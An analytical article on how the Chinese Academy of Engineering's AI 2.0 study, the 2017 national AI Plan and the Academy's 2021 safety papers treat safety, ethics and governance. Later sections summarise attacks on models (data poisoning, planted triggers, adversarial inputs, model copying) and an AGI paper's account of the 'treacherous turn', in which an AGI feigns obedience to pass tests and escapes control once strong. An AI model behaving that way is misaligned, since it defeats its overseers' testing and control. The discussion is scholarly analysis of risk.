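# Safety, ethics and governance in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's AI 2.0 studies

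## The AI 2.0 study and what it said about risk, up to early 2017

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) is a national body of elected engineers that advises the Chinese government. Between 2015 and 2018 it ran a study of what it called "AI 2.0", a new stage of artificial intelligence (AI) built on big data, online crowds, mixed media, human-machine cooperation and autonomous systems. The study fed into the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017 with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. In both the study and the 2017 Plan, progress in AI was the main goal, and rules on risk were meant to support it.

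Chinese bodies have since published many principles and rules for AI. It is hard to tell how concerned the Academy's engineers already were about safety, ethics and governance at the start, because the project's published papers are mostly technical and its history comes largely from participants.

### From a consulting project to a national plan

Pan Yunhe led the study. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Pan trained as an architect, moved into computer graphics and computer-aided design, and was president of Zhejiang University from 1995 to 2006, then executive vice president of the Academy until 2014. Pan had left that post by the time the AI 2.0 project began, but could still take ideas directly to the Academy's leaders.

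Wu Fei, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and a co-author of Pan's, gives the fullest dated account in *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (Wu 2019), presented at a workshop on research funding. According to Wu, the idea took shape in July 2015, when Pan discussed it with Xu Kuangdi, a former president of the Academy, and Zhou Ji, then its president. The Academy approved the project on 21 December 2015 and launched it in Beijing on 22 March 2016. At the launch, senior figures urged the team to "lay eggs along the way" (沿途下蛋), meaning to put results to use before the study ended. The team therefore wrote a separate proposal for a national "China AI 2.0" science and technology programme and sent it to the central leadership in mid-May. On 17 July, in Shanghai, the team heard the leaders' written response.

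The leadership therefore received about two months' work, not the finished study, which the Academy signed off only in April 2018, nine months after the Plan came out. Anything the team wrote about risk late in the project may have come too late to shape the Plan.

There is a second source for the next step. On 1 September 2016 the Academy hosted the founding meeting of an expert committee for AI 2.0, and a Fudan University dean joined the committee's group on big data. *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), Fudan's notice of the event, reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had commissioned the Academy to draw up a medium- and long-term strategy for AI leadership in 2030. This is the best evidence for the Academy's drafting role, because Fudan published it ten months before the Plan existed and had no reason to claim credit for it. Wu's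 slides date from 2019, when the Plan was already a success and people had reason to claim a part in it.

The wording of the texts also supports this. Wu's slide about the Shanghai meeting includes a sentence to the effect that the rapid development of AI technology will profoundly change human social life and the world. Without the word "technology", the Chinese sentence is identical to the opening sentence of the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the Chinese original of the Plan. A few lines later, the State Council listed the priorities of the new stage of AI, which match the five research directions of the Academy's project.

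A leading group on science and technology reform, the State Council's executive meeting and the Standing Committee of the Politburo each reviewed the draft before publication. On 15 November 2017, MOST announced a 27-member strategic advisory committee headed by Pan. The membership list in CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* includes all the researchers whom Wu named as leading the AI 2.0 sub-projects.

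Wu, Pan and others returned to the subject in a 2020 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, by which time they counted AI ethics among the challenges facing the country. Many of the paper's authors had taken part in different stages of the Plan, according to *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI*, a technology news report by Synced. Their participation doesn't show who wrote any given clause, and their concern about ethics in 2020 is poor evidence of what they thought in 2016.

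### What the project studied

Five of the project's seven sub-projects each took one research direction:

- Big-data intelligence, which Pan headed in person, turns large bodies of data into usable knowledge and knowledge into action.
- Crowd intelligence, under Li Wei of Beihang University, organises people and machines over the internet to solve problems together, as when 165,000 volunteers traced nerve connections in the online game EyeWire.
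- Cross-media intelligence, under Gao Wen of Peking University, combines language, images and sound so that machines can recognise their surroundings.
- Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence, under Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, joins human and machine abilities in a single system.
- Autonomous intelligent systems, under Wu Cheng of Tsinghua University, covers self-directing vehicles, machinery and factories.

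A sixth group worked on applications. It was led by Li Bohu of the missile and aerospace company CASIC, and its deputy heads included Li Lanjuan of Zhejiang University and Wu Zhiqiang of Tongji University. A seventh group drew the results together. None of the seven had law, ethics or social effects as its subject, though the last two groups could have taken them up.

### Three Chinese terms

Interpretations of these documents often depend on a few Chinese words whose meanings English divides between separate words. *Anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection against accidents, and security, meaning protection against deliberate harm. Both senses appear in Wu's slides. The word means security in the name of a state project on "national cyberspace *anquan*", but a translator could defend either "safe" or "secure" in a heading from the 2017 Plan about an "*anquan* and convenient intelligent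 society". A Chinese sentence in favour of AI *anquan* may therefore be about a car that misjudges a bend, a foreign intruder in the car's software, or both.

"Secure and controllable" (安全可控) is a standard policy phrase for technology that is safe or secure and stays under control. The similar phrase "independent and controllable" (自主可控) describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. A chip designed and made entirely in China can be independent and controllable even if the model running on it behaves unpredictably. Counting occurrences of "controllable" is therefore a bad way to measure how much a Chinese document discusses controlling AI. The word for "independent", *zizhu* (自主), is also ambiguous, because engineers use it for autonomous machines, which act without an operator. In Fudan's notice, the project's "autonomous unmanned systems" became a "self-service unmanned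 system".

### Pan's paper of December 2016

Pan presented the ideas to an international readership in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), a five-page paper in the Academy's journal *Engineering*. The paper reviewed sixty years of AI, explained why a new stage had begun and recommended how China should respond.

Early in the paper, Pan described how AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Pan then reported that "several famous scientists" had warned in the newspapers that fully developed AI could end the human race and that computers would overtake humans within a hundred years. Pan's references for both warnings are news stories about one man, the physicist Stephen Hawking. Pan neither endorsed nor disputed the warnings, but presented them as a sign of how much attention AI was attracting. The next paragraph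 turns to a magazine report about the field's revival.

The paper's closest thing to a reply to the warnings comes later, in a passage introducing hybrid systems. Pan wrote that people often ask whether machines will surpass human intelligence. He thought they may in specialised fields, but that for general intelligence this was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years". He gave no argument for the figure and cited nobody. Hawking's horizon was a century, so both men could have been right. Since machines would not soon match people in general intelligence, Pan argued, it was better to combine the two and get "1 + 1 > 2". He did not infer that the warnings could wait, though a reader in government could easily have done so.

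Pan did acknowledge that deep-learning models are hard to explain, a technical weakness that later became a common concern in AI governance, and wrote that AI 2.0 should produce machine learning that is "both explainable and more general". Regulators tend to want explanations so that a patient or a defendant can contest a decision. Pan instead treated the difficulty of explaining models, along with their difficulty in generalising, as a limit on performance, and called for better ways of turning data into knowledge. That research might well also improve accountability, but accountability was not the stated motive.

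In his history of AI, Pan described three setbacks: the 1973 British report in which James Lighthill dismissed much of AI research; Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which had spent 850 million dollars by 1992 without a breakthrough; and Cyc, an attempt begun in 1984 to write down all common-sense knowledge by hand. He concluded from them that AI fails when it does not fit the information environment of its day. The harm in each case was wasted effort or lost funding, and his history does not cover systems that work as designed but still hurt someone.

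Pan also left out questions of risk and ethics where the subject invited them. Pan noted that the US military, after trials of a four-legged "mechanical mule", was going back to unmanned combat vehicles, and used this to argue that autonomous machinery is more promising than robots modelled on animals. Pan did not discuss whether such vehicles should choose their own targets. Pan also predicted that AI would become so close to human life that it would be part of the body, and described sensors throughout cities, but did not mention consent or privacy. "Safety" appears between "order" and "evolution" in a list of properties that crowd-intelligence platforms should have, and "intelligent security" appears as a possible application of cross-media technology, but neither is explained.

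The paper closes with a single sentence under its own heading, in which Pan suggested that scientists and think tanks cooperate across borders on the "appropriate development" of AI because of its influence on humanity. Pan did not say what would make development inappropriate. The five-page paper has no section on ethics or law, though Pan found room for the size of China's search-engine market (about 60 billion yuan), its sales of industrial robots (56,000 in 2014) and the number of its cities building "intelligent city" projects (more than 330). Pan was making a case for investment and chose evidence that supported it.

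### The papers of early 2017

A month later the project's researchers filled a special issue of the journal *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*. Pan's editorial, *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (2017), opens with almost the same account of sensors, big data and e-commerce as the *Engineering* paper. Eleven papers follow. They include surveys of crowd intelligence, cross-media reasoning, machine perception, unmanned systems and intelligent manufacturing, along with narrower studies of topics such as how a robotic car locates itself and detects obstacles. None has safety, ethics, law or risk in its title, which rules out a paper devoted to the risks of AI 2.0 as such. Some still bear on safety, since obstacle detection is safety engineering in the ordinary sense and a survey of unmanned vehicles can hardly avoid the subject of collisions.

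The opening survey, *Challenges and opportunities* (Zhuang, Wu and Chen, 2017), is the paper most closely tied to the project's leadership, since both Pan and Wu helped to write it. It proposed combining data-driven learning with human knowledge to reach "explainable, robust, and general AI". Safety researchers also want robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change, but Zhuang and colleagues did not mention any hazard from lacking it in their abstract. They also named artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a future direction, and the Chinese version of the abstract uses "strong AI" (强人工智能), a term also found in the Academy's later safety studies.

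This seems inconsistent with Pan's sixty years, published only weeks before. The explanation is probably the definition of AGI. The term usually means AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks, but Zhuang and colleagues defined it as the ability to learn from experience in a general context. Researchers could pursue AGI in that more modest sense for decades without expecting it to outdo people. The definition also means that the survey presents AGI purely as a research aim, and its abstract does not discuss how anyone would keep such a system under control.

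Hybrid-augmented intelligence is the best candidate for a safety idea in the AI 2.0 studies, because one form of it keeps a person in the loop and the system cannot complete its task without human participation. Later governance documents in many countries contain provisions that sound identical, but Zheng Nanning, who headed the sub-project, gave a different reason for the approach in the journal's next issue. In *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017) argued that machines cannot completely replace people, however intelligent they become, because human life is uncertain and vulnerable and human problems are open-ended. The Chinese abstract is plainer and describes uncertainty, fragility and openness as properties of the problems people face. Human judgement goes into the system because the machine could not otherwise solve those problems.

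That is an argument from competence. An argument from safety would be that the person should stay involved even when the machine is better at the task, so that somebody can stop it and somebody is responsible for the result. Both arguments often lead to the same design, such as a car whose driver can take the wheel. They lead to different conclusions about the second form of hybrid intelligence that Zheng and colleagues described, in which engineers build a model of human cognition into the learning system itself. Such a system might reason more like a person, with intuition and a sense of cause and effect. That would address the concern about competence, but it would not provide human oversight.

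Zheng and colleagues cite early work on adversarial examples (inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a neural network misread them), a study of trust in automation, and one on safety and autonomy in military settings. Some of China's leading AI engineers therefore knew part of the safety literature by early 2017, though Zheng and colleagues did not base their argument for keeping people in the loop on it.

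### The unsettled part of the record

The evidence above comes from papers written by engineers for engineers, which seldom discuss legislation in any country. The project also produced a book-length report, 中国人工智能2.0发展战略研究 ("Research on the development strategy of China's AI 2.0"), which Wu said had ten chapters. A book of that size could easily include a chapter on policy, law or ethics, so the study may have covered these subjects even if the technical papers did not. The list of sub-projects makes a large effort on ethics unlikely but does not rule out a short one.

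The Plan contains passages on law, ethics and safety that have no counterpart in Pan's paper of December 2016. They were written between the spring of 2016, when the Academy's team drafted its proposal, and July 2017. The drafters may have been the Academy's experts working under the ministry's commission, officials at MOST, or one of the bodies that reviewed the draft. The AI 2.0 team supplied the Plan's research agenda, but that alone is not enough to credit it with the Plan's treatment of risk, because neither Wu nor Fudan University named the drafters of individual passages.

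## Safety, ethics, law and social impact in the 2017 Plan

The 2017 Plan has six parts. Part I describes China's position in AI, and part II sets goals. Part III lists tasks in research, industry and public services. Part IV covers funding and facilities, part V lists supporting measures, and part VI assigns responsibility for the work. Most of the text on risk is in items (1), (4) and (5) of part V, with shorter passages in parts I and II.

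Li Meng, a vice minister at MOST, told reporters on 21 July 2017 that the ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Academy had drafted the Plan together with other bodies, according to a transcript from China's State Council Information Office (2017). The Academy therefore shares responsibility for the passages on risk, although Li didn't say who wrote them. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the usual English version, departs from the Chinese original in several of these passages, and some of the errors make the drafters look less concerned with ethics than they were.

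### Uncertainties, attributes and dates

Part I of the Plan opens with four paragraphs on AI's new stage, international competition, economic growth and public services, then turns to "uncertainties". It calls AI a disruptive technology that might change the structure of employment, strain law and social ethics, violate personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The Plan says that while developing AI vigorously, China must take the possible *anquan* risks very seriously, act early to prevent them, and ensure that AI develops in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way.

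DigiChina's English translation rendered "social ethics" (社会伦理) as "social theories". The Chinese words for ethics (伦理) and theory (理论) share a character and are easy to confuse. The translators made the same mistake in the Plan's final paragraph, on guiding public opinion, so their readers miss both the first and the last mention of ethics in the Plan.

Part II organises the Plan around four slogans, one of which is to "grasp the two attributes" of AI, the technical and the social. The drafters explained that the government should push research and applications as hard as it can, but should also anticipate problems. It should coordinate its industrial, innovation and social policies so that encouragement and "reasonable regulation" (合理规制) go together. The drafters did not say which should take priority when the two conflict.

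Part II also sets dates for rules on AI, alongside targets for the size of the industry:

| Year | Law, ethics and safety | Core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some fields | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; capabilities for *anquan* assessment and control | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | A more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies | Over 1 trillion yuan |

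Officials can check the right-hand column against statistics, but whether the promises in the middle column have been met is open to argument. Only the 2025 promise has its own bullet point. The 2020 promise comes at the end of a bullet about improving the environment for AI development, and the 2030 promise shares one with research bases and talent training. The word for "control" in the 2025 promise is *guankong* (管控), which usually means management by an authority. The promise was that the state would be able to inspect and restrain AI, not that engineers would know how to keep a system under control.

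Later summaries sometimes make these promises sound stronger than they are. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, describe the 2020 goal as rules for "vital areas" of AI, but the Chinese phrase (部分领域) means only "some fields". The 2025 goal is loose too, because a collection of separate regulations could count as a first "system" without a national AI law. The State Council no longer listed such a law in its legislative plan for that year, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025).

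### Liability, ethics and the law

Item V(1), "Formulate laws, regulations and ethical norms that promote the development of AI", calls for research on civil and criminal liability, the protection of privacy and property, and the secure use of information. It also calls for a system of traceability and accountability, so that investigators could work out how an AI system caused harm and who should be held responsible.

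The same sentence calls for clarifying the "legal subject" (法律主体) of AI and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. A legal subject is a person or organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. The clause may concern only which company or person is responsible for a machine, or it may allow the machine itself to be treated as a legal subject; the drafters did not specify which. DigiChina's translation, "the main body of AI", obscures this legal question.

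The 2017 Plan put self-driving cars and service robots first in line for safety regulations because their applications were already fairly advanced. Its stated purpose was to lay a legal foundation for the rapid use of new technology. Such rules can both speed adoption and protect the public. For example, a carmaker may hold its cars back if it doesn't know who pays after a crash, and an injured pedestrian needs to know this too.

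The passages on ethics are more abstract. The Plan calls for research on the ethics and "behavioural science" of AI, a "multi-level" structure for moral judgement and an ethical framework for cooperation between people and machines, without explaining any of them. Its call for a code of conduct is clearer, since the code would bind the people who design and develop AI products. DigiChina's translation omits these people and refers to an "ethical code of conduct and R&D design for AI products". V(1) also calls for assessing AI's potential harms and benefits and for preparing responses to emergencies in complex settings. It ends with international cooperation, including joint research on safety supervision and on what it calls "robot alienation" (机器人异化).

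### Supervision, testing and jobs

Item V(4) is about supervision and evaluation. DigiChina's translators used "security" throughout it for *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". In an August 2017 comment on a post by fortyeridania (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, on the internet forum LessWrong, Wei Dai objected that they had not chosen between the two words by context, and retranslated the item. In Dai's version most of the item concerns safety, though "security" is still the right word in the opening clause, which covers national security and the protection of secrets. "Safety" fits the later sentences better, because they deal with testing products and overseeing their design.

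The 2017 Plan calls for a mechanism to monitor AI and give early warning of danger, supported by continuous forecasting of the technology. It focuses on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Supervision would have two tiers, with developers accountable for design and regulators overseeing use, so that it covers every stage from algorithm to product to application. The Plan says companies should regulate themselves, but it also calls for heavier penalties for misusing data, invading privacy and violating ethics.

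The testing provisions are the most technical part of V(4). They call for *anquan* certification, a test platform that works across fields, and test methods and indicators that cover a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty, explainability and potential economic impact. Part III adds a national platform that would develop tools for testing the *anquan* of algorithms. Pan had treated the difficulty of explaining deep-learning models as a limit on performance, and Part III does the same, pairing explainability with the ability to generalise. V(4) makes explainability something for evaluators to check alongside risk, which Pan's paper of December 2016 does not propose.

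Item V(5) calls for research on how AI changes employment and the demand for skills, and for a system of lifelong learning run through universities, vocational schools, private trainers and employers. It says retraining should ensure that people in simple, repetitive work, and people who have lost their jobs to AI, move smoothly into other work. The Chinese text mentions the second group explicitly (因人工智能失业的人员), but the English translation merges the two groups. Item V(2) adds that China should adapt its education, medical, insurance and social assistance policies to AI. Neither item gives a budget or an estimate of how many workers will need help.

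At the briefing, a reporter raised the controversy over a Baidu driverless car on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road and asked how the government would handle the problems of fast development. Li did not discuss the car, but replied that AI's effects on the economy and society were controllable overall. He said that machines and assembly lines had also put people out of work, but that technology created far more jobs than it destroyed in the long run. Another vice minister, Wang Zhigang, was more direct about the dangers. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), he acknowledged that AI might cause unemployment and disrupt social ethics, and said that stronger supervision would deal with data misuse and invasions of privacy.

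### The share of the text

V(1) and V(4) make up roughly 4 per cent of the Plan's English translation and 4.3 per cent of the Chinese text. In Chinese, V(1) has 389 characters and V(4) has 473, by a hand count that includes headings and punctuation. The whole Plan has about 19,900 characters, estimated from the length of its printed lines. Adding V(5) (221 characters), the paragraph on uncertainties (171), the one on the two attributes (105) and the dated promises (88) raises the share to 7.3 per cent.

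Even the larger figure is slightly low, because it omits scattered clauses such as those on safety rules for robots and on machine learning that protects privacy. It is also weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because the Plan covers so many subjects that few get much space. V(4) is longer than the item on public security, which has about 310 characters by the same method, more than a third of them on food safety and natural disasters, and longer than the item on military-civilian integration, which has about 280.

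The government's own summary is better evidence of emphasis. The Chinese State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), an English digest published on the day of the Plan's release, covers research, industry, public services, defence and funding at some length. Law, ethics and supervision get two sentences at the end, one of which covers supervision alongside technology standards and intellectual property.

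### Did governance serve development?

The heading of V(1) is the usual evidence that the Plan treated law and ethics as ways to promote AI development. The introduction to part V also says that the purpose of all the supporting measures is the "healthy and rapid" development of AI. The Plan does not name any application that China should not build, or any test result that should stop a product from going on sale.

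Part III of the Plan calls for police products that combine video analysis with biometric recognition, and part I describes AI as irreplaceable in keeping society stable, partly because it can detect changes in what groups of people think and feel. One sentence of the Plan calls for both corporate self-regulation and heavier penalties for invading privacy, but the Plan proposes no equivalent limit on the police. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report from MERICS, a German research institute on China, argues that the leadership sees no contradiction here because it ranks national security and stability above individual privacy; on that view, surveillance itself contributes to *anquan*.

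Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the Plan's translators, nevertheless called its recognition of the need for legal and ethical principles "uncommonly foresighted" in a commentary by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. They added that Chinese rules would reflect the government's own ideology, and they did not compare the Plan with other countries' strategies. The Plan went much further than Pan's paper, which had one sentence on "appropriate development". Within seven months, it had added to the research agenda deadlines for law, a proposal for certification and a scheme for supervising AI from design to use.

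It is less certain whether anyone had to act on these commitments. In the same commentary, Rogier Creemers compared the Plan to a list for Santa and warned that some of its phrases were included to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. Creemers did not say which phrases, and also thought that the government had committed real political capital to the document. Roberts and colleagues likewise describe the Plan as a "wish list" from which companies and local governments could choose. They note that local officials win promotion through economic performance, which gives them a much stronger reason to build AI industrial parks than to write ethics codes.

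That objection is weaker for national law, for which mayors were not responsible. Part VI makes a central leading group on science and technology reform responsible for promoting AI legislation, and it requires annual and mid-term reviews of progress. It names no body to run the safety assessments or write the ethical norms. "Development-first" is therefore a fair description of the Plan's priorities, but the Plan also commits the government to specific governance work by set dates, so others could judge its progress.

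### General AI and loss of control

Some American analysts believe the Plan had a more ambitious aim than its industrial targets suggest. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, pointed out that the word "brain" appears 27 times in the Plan and that two of its eight areas of basic theory concern links between AI and the brain. They also connected its phrase "first-mover advantage" with a scenario from the AI safety literature, in which a country with an early lead uses its AI to pull further ahead until nobody can catch up. They were cautious about AGI, writing that the focus on the brain invited speculation about such a goal and that research might reach AGI unintentionally. Two years later, in a report for CSET, Hannas, Chang and two colleagues went further, writing that the Plan had announced China's intent to create AGI and had named general AI as a key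 to a first-mover advantage.

The Chinese text doesn't support the stronger claim. The term for general AI (通用人工智能) appears once, at the end of a list of research topics under big-data intelligence, where the drafters asked for "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of it. "First-mover advantage" appears in the opening paragraph and in a principle about leading through technology, and neither passage mentions general AI. CSET cites the Plan as a whole, without giving a passage. Its report relies mainly on 850 papers published by researchers in China from 2018 to 2022, on topics that CSET judged to be steps towards AGI. The papers are good evidence that Chinese scientists were working in that direction, but not of what the State Council had announced in 2017.

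A sentence in Part III supports the claim better. It sets the goal of hybrid-augmented intelligence whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed" human intelligence. If the hybrid is a person working with a machine, this is a modest goal, since a doctor with a good diagnostic program may already outperform a doctor alone. But Zheng and colleagues also used the term for machines with a built-in model of human cognition, and a machine of that kind that met the goal would be close to AGI. The drafters did not say which kind of hybrid they meant or set a date for reaching the goal.

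Li's briefing suggests that the ministry did not expect AGI within the life of the Plan. Asked what "new generation" meant, Li distinguished weak AI, strong AI and super AI. Li said that strong AI, which would come very close to human intelligence, needed breakthroughs in brain science, and that experts abroad generally expected it around 2050, twenty years after the Plan's last target. The new generation of AI was built on big data, with some ideas from the brain. Li's answer to a reporter can't settle the meaning of a State Council document, but the ministry had helped to draft the Plan. The Plan probably supported general AI as one research topic among many and did not make it a national goal for 2030.

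"Robot alienation" is the only phrase in the risk passages that might refer to machines escaping human control. Dai explained that the Chinese word (异化) combines characters for "different" and "transform", and that Chinese writers normally use it for Marx's theory of alienation. A web search for the full phrase found little besides the Plan itself. Dai guessed that it meant robots developing alien values, while another commenter relayed a friend's suggestion that it meant robots taking people's jobs. The context supports Dai's reading, because the sentence pairs the phrase with safety supervision as a problem for international research, and the Plan deals with unemployment elsewhere. That reading remains a guess, and the Plan asks only for research on the problem.

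The rest of the risk text covers dangers other than loss of control, which is missing from the list of uncertainties in part I. The long-term concern in V(4) is social ethics. That item requires the government to keep AI development "within a safe and controllable range" (安全可控范围), but its specific measures regulate products and companies. The paragraph that sets the goal of hybrid intelligence at or above the human level contains no safety condition. If the drafters shared Li's view that strong AI was more than thirty years away, they had little reason to add one to a plan that ended in 2030.

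## The Academy's own safety and ethics studies from 2019

In March 2019, twenty months after the State Council issued the 2017 Plan, the Academy launched a major consulting project on the *anquan* of new-generation AI (2019-ZD-01). The project's Chinese title also includes "independent and controllable" (自主可控), so it covered China's reliance on foreign technology as well as the dangers of AI itself. The Academy's journal, *Strategic Study of CAE*, published seven papers from the project in June 2021. Their English heading translates "independent" as "Autonomous", which could suggest that the project was partly about self-directing machines.

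One of the seven papers is about ethics, which had no sub-project of its own in the AI 2.0 study. Another is about the risk that people could not control AGI. The other five use *anquan* in several senses.

### The range of *anquan*

The researchers who wrote on content security used the term to mean both protecting information from theft and tampering and making sure that what people publish meets the country's political, legal and moral standards, which in practice includes censorship. They recommended building a large simulation of society for rehearsing "attack and defence" in public opinion. They also explained clearly how AI models can fail under attack. Whether a model filters political speech or reads X-rays, an attacker can poison its training data, plant a hidden trigger that makes it err on cue, alter inputs to mislead it, or copy it by querying it repeatedly.

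In one of two papers on cyber security, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* (2021), Jia, Fang and colleagues expected AI to make attacks more frequent and harder to detect. They recommended using AI in China's defences and evaluating the security of the AI tools themselves.

In *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2021) identified dependence on other countries as the danger. They wrote that China's chip manufacturing was two generations behind the best abroad, with lithography machines the main bottleneck, and that its AI firms relied heavily on foreign open-source software. Trade friction with the United States made the problem urgent. None of their five policy recommendations concerns how an AI system behaves once it is running.

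Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation*, asked whether groups of drones, driverless vehicles and crewless ships work reliably, keep their communications secret and stay under their owners' control, and how they affect society. They expected job losses, and they acknowledged that a technical failure or a misjudgement in military use could kill people, a risk that Pan had not raised. But they also urged China to build up these systems for war, including the ability to "take the initiative" against foreign threats. They considered harm from machines that think for themselves "only a distant assumption" with current technology.

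### The 2021 paper on AGI

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is about that assumption. Liu Yuqing was the lead author. The other six included Gao Wen, who had led the AI 2.0 sub-project on cross-media intelligence, and Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has also headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. Gao and Huang both sat on the strategic advisory committee that Pan chaired. The English version uses "security" for *anquan* throughout, although most of the risks it covers are accidents or loss of control.

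The authors used "AGI" in roughly its usual sense but also associated it with consciousness and values of its own. They thought that within 20 years scientists might understand the brain in enough detail to design a "neurocomputer", a machine that passes signals in spikes as neurons do, and that AGI might run on it. They wrote about a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, and their account of AGI does not include large language models.

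They named three sources of risk. The first is that people cannot explain how the models work. If a neurocomputer diagnoses a patient and nobody knows which factors it used, doctors can judge its reliability only from statistics and cannot tell whether noise in the signals affected the result.

The second source is unreliable algorithms and hardware. The examples are a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for its hardware to store, and the Wall Street "flash crash", which the authors blamed on a wrong assumption built into a trading system. In both cases the software followed its instructions in conditions its designers had not foreseen. The authors expected hackers to add to the danger once AGI was widely used.

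The third source is "uncontrollable consciousness". The authors wrote that people can control the first version of an AGI well enough, but that the system could then redesign itself repeatedly, each version better at redesign than the last, until it far surpassed human understanding. The argument depends much more on this self-improvement than on consciousness, because a system with no inner experience could improve itself in the same way and be just as hard to control.

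#### Capability, motivation and behaviour

Liu Yuqing and colleagues proposed assessing an AGI by its capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, they borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human skills as a landscape and computers' abilities as a rising sea. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design, because machines then replace people in AI research and nobody can permanently guarantee the algorithms those machines produce. Motivation matters most after that point. Liu and colleagues saw no cause for worry in an AI that people can still control, but thought that one that surpasses people in every ability may stop obeying. They called this the "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

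The paper's most important conclusion is that monitoring an AGI early in its development gives people no rational basis for predicting its later reliability. It compares supervising an AGI to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot fully check its work, as managers do for shareholders. An AGI would be harder to supervise than a person because it could analyse its position and change its strategy to suit. Bostrom's treacherous turn shows why this undermines testing. In that scenario, an AGI has aims that its developers would reject. While it is weak and they can still switch it off, obedience is its best way to protect those aims, so it passes the same tests as an AGI that shares its developers' values.

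This conclusion also affects the 2017 Plan, which relied on *anquan* certification and a national test platform. Such tests can still catch a driverless car that brakes too late, since the car would not hide the fault. The scheme has no scale or threshold for any of its three dimensions, so a laboratory could not use it to decide whether a particular system was safe.

#### Remedies and their weaknesses

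For the research stage, the authors wanted better theory and more explainable models, and strict limits on an AGI's values. They thought the part of the system that forms its values would be too complex to constrain directly, so engineers should write explicit rules for its actions, monitor what it does and interrupt it from outside when it strays. They also proposed four technical standards, one of which concerns security. They argued for the standards on model design and training in large part because these would make AI run faster on specialised chips.

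For the stage when AGI is in use, they took from Bostrom four ways of choosing a machine's motives, then considered giving the machine human values.

| Remedy | How it would work | Weakness the authors admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct specification | Programmers write down rules or goals | Nobody could get the rules right first time; a machine told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles |
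| Domesticity | The machine's final goal makes it limit its own ambitions | None given |
| Augmentation | Engineers start from a system with acceptable motives and make it more capable | The motives may not survive the increase in ability |
| Indirect normativity | Engineers specify a process by which the machine works out its own norms | None given |
| Loading human values | The machine acquires values through simulated evolution or by learning from rewards | Human values took millions of years to form, and copying the process would require emulating a whole brain |

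The paper openly acknowledges these weaknesses but does not reconcile them with its own advice. It recommends explicit rules for an AGI's actions, then says that a complete set of rules seems impossible under current conditions. It calls for AGI to "learn to learn", but concludes that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. A newsletter essay, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, makes similar criticisms. According to the essay, the paper uses "consciousness" both for a desirable way of learning and for a dangerous tendency to evade control, and it calls evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route" to human values shortly before calling the same task extremely difficult. These are fair objections to the paper as a research plan, but they do less to weaken its account of the risks, which draws mostly on more developed work.

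Much of that work was foreign. Besides Bostrom's book, the authors drew on *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, which had popularised Moravec's landscape. Their conclusion also follows Bostrom. They wrote that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic", so humanity should design a controlled explosion with the right starting conditions. Bostrom had been less categorical, titling a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" The authors acknowledged that China was behind the international frontier on AGI security, and that its academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to making AGI safe.

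Liu Yuqing and colleagues gave no date for AGI and reported that some scientists thought it was decades away, so they did not directly contradict Pan's 60-year forecast for general intelligence. But they argued that researchers needed safeguards and codes of conduct even though nobody knew when AGI would arrive. They also cast doubt on Pan's preference for combining people with machines. A human partner offers little protection against an AGI whose motives, as they wrote, people cannot continuously monitor. According to the newsletter essay, Huang's own forecasts have consistently put AGI at around 2045, about thirty years earlier than Pan's.

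### Ethics, law and engineering tools

Gao Wen also co-wrote the project's ethics paper with lead author Liu Lu. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021) deals mainly with harms that had already begun to appear, and sorts them into five groups: the rights of machines and people, a crisis of social trust, insecure data, flawed algorithms, and disputes over ownership and liability.

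The authors blamed a series of car crashes on a combination of exaggerated claims about driver-assistance systems and drivers who gave up control. They described forged voices and faces, hacked cameras and children's monitors, and an illegal trade in personal data. They argued that algorithms are not objective, because designers' prejudices enter the code and the system may then amplify those prejudices. They also warned that recommendation systems can confine people to opinions they already hold.

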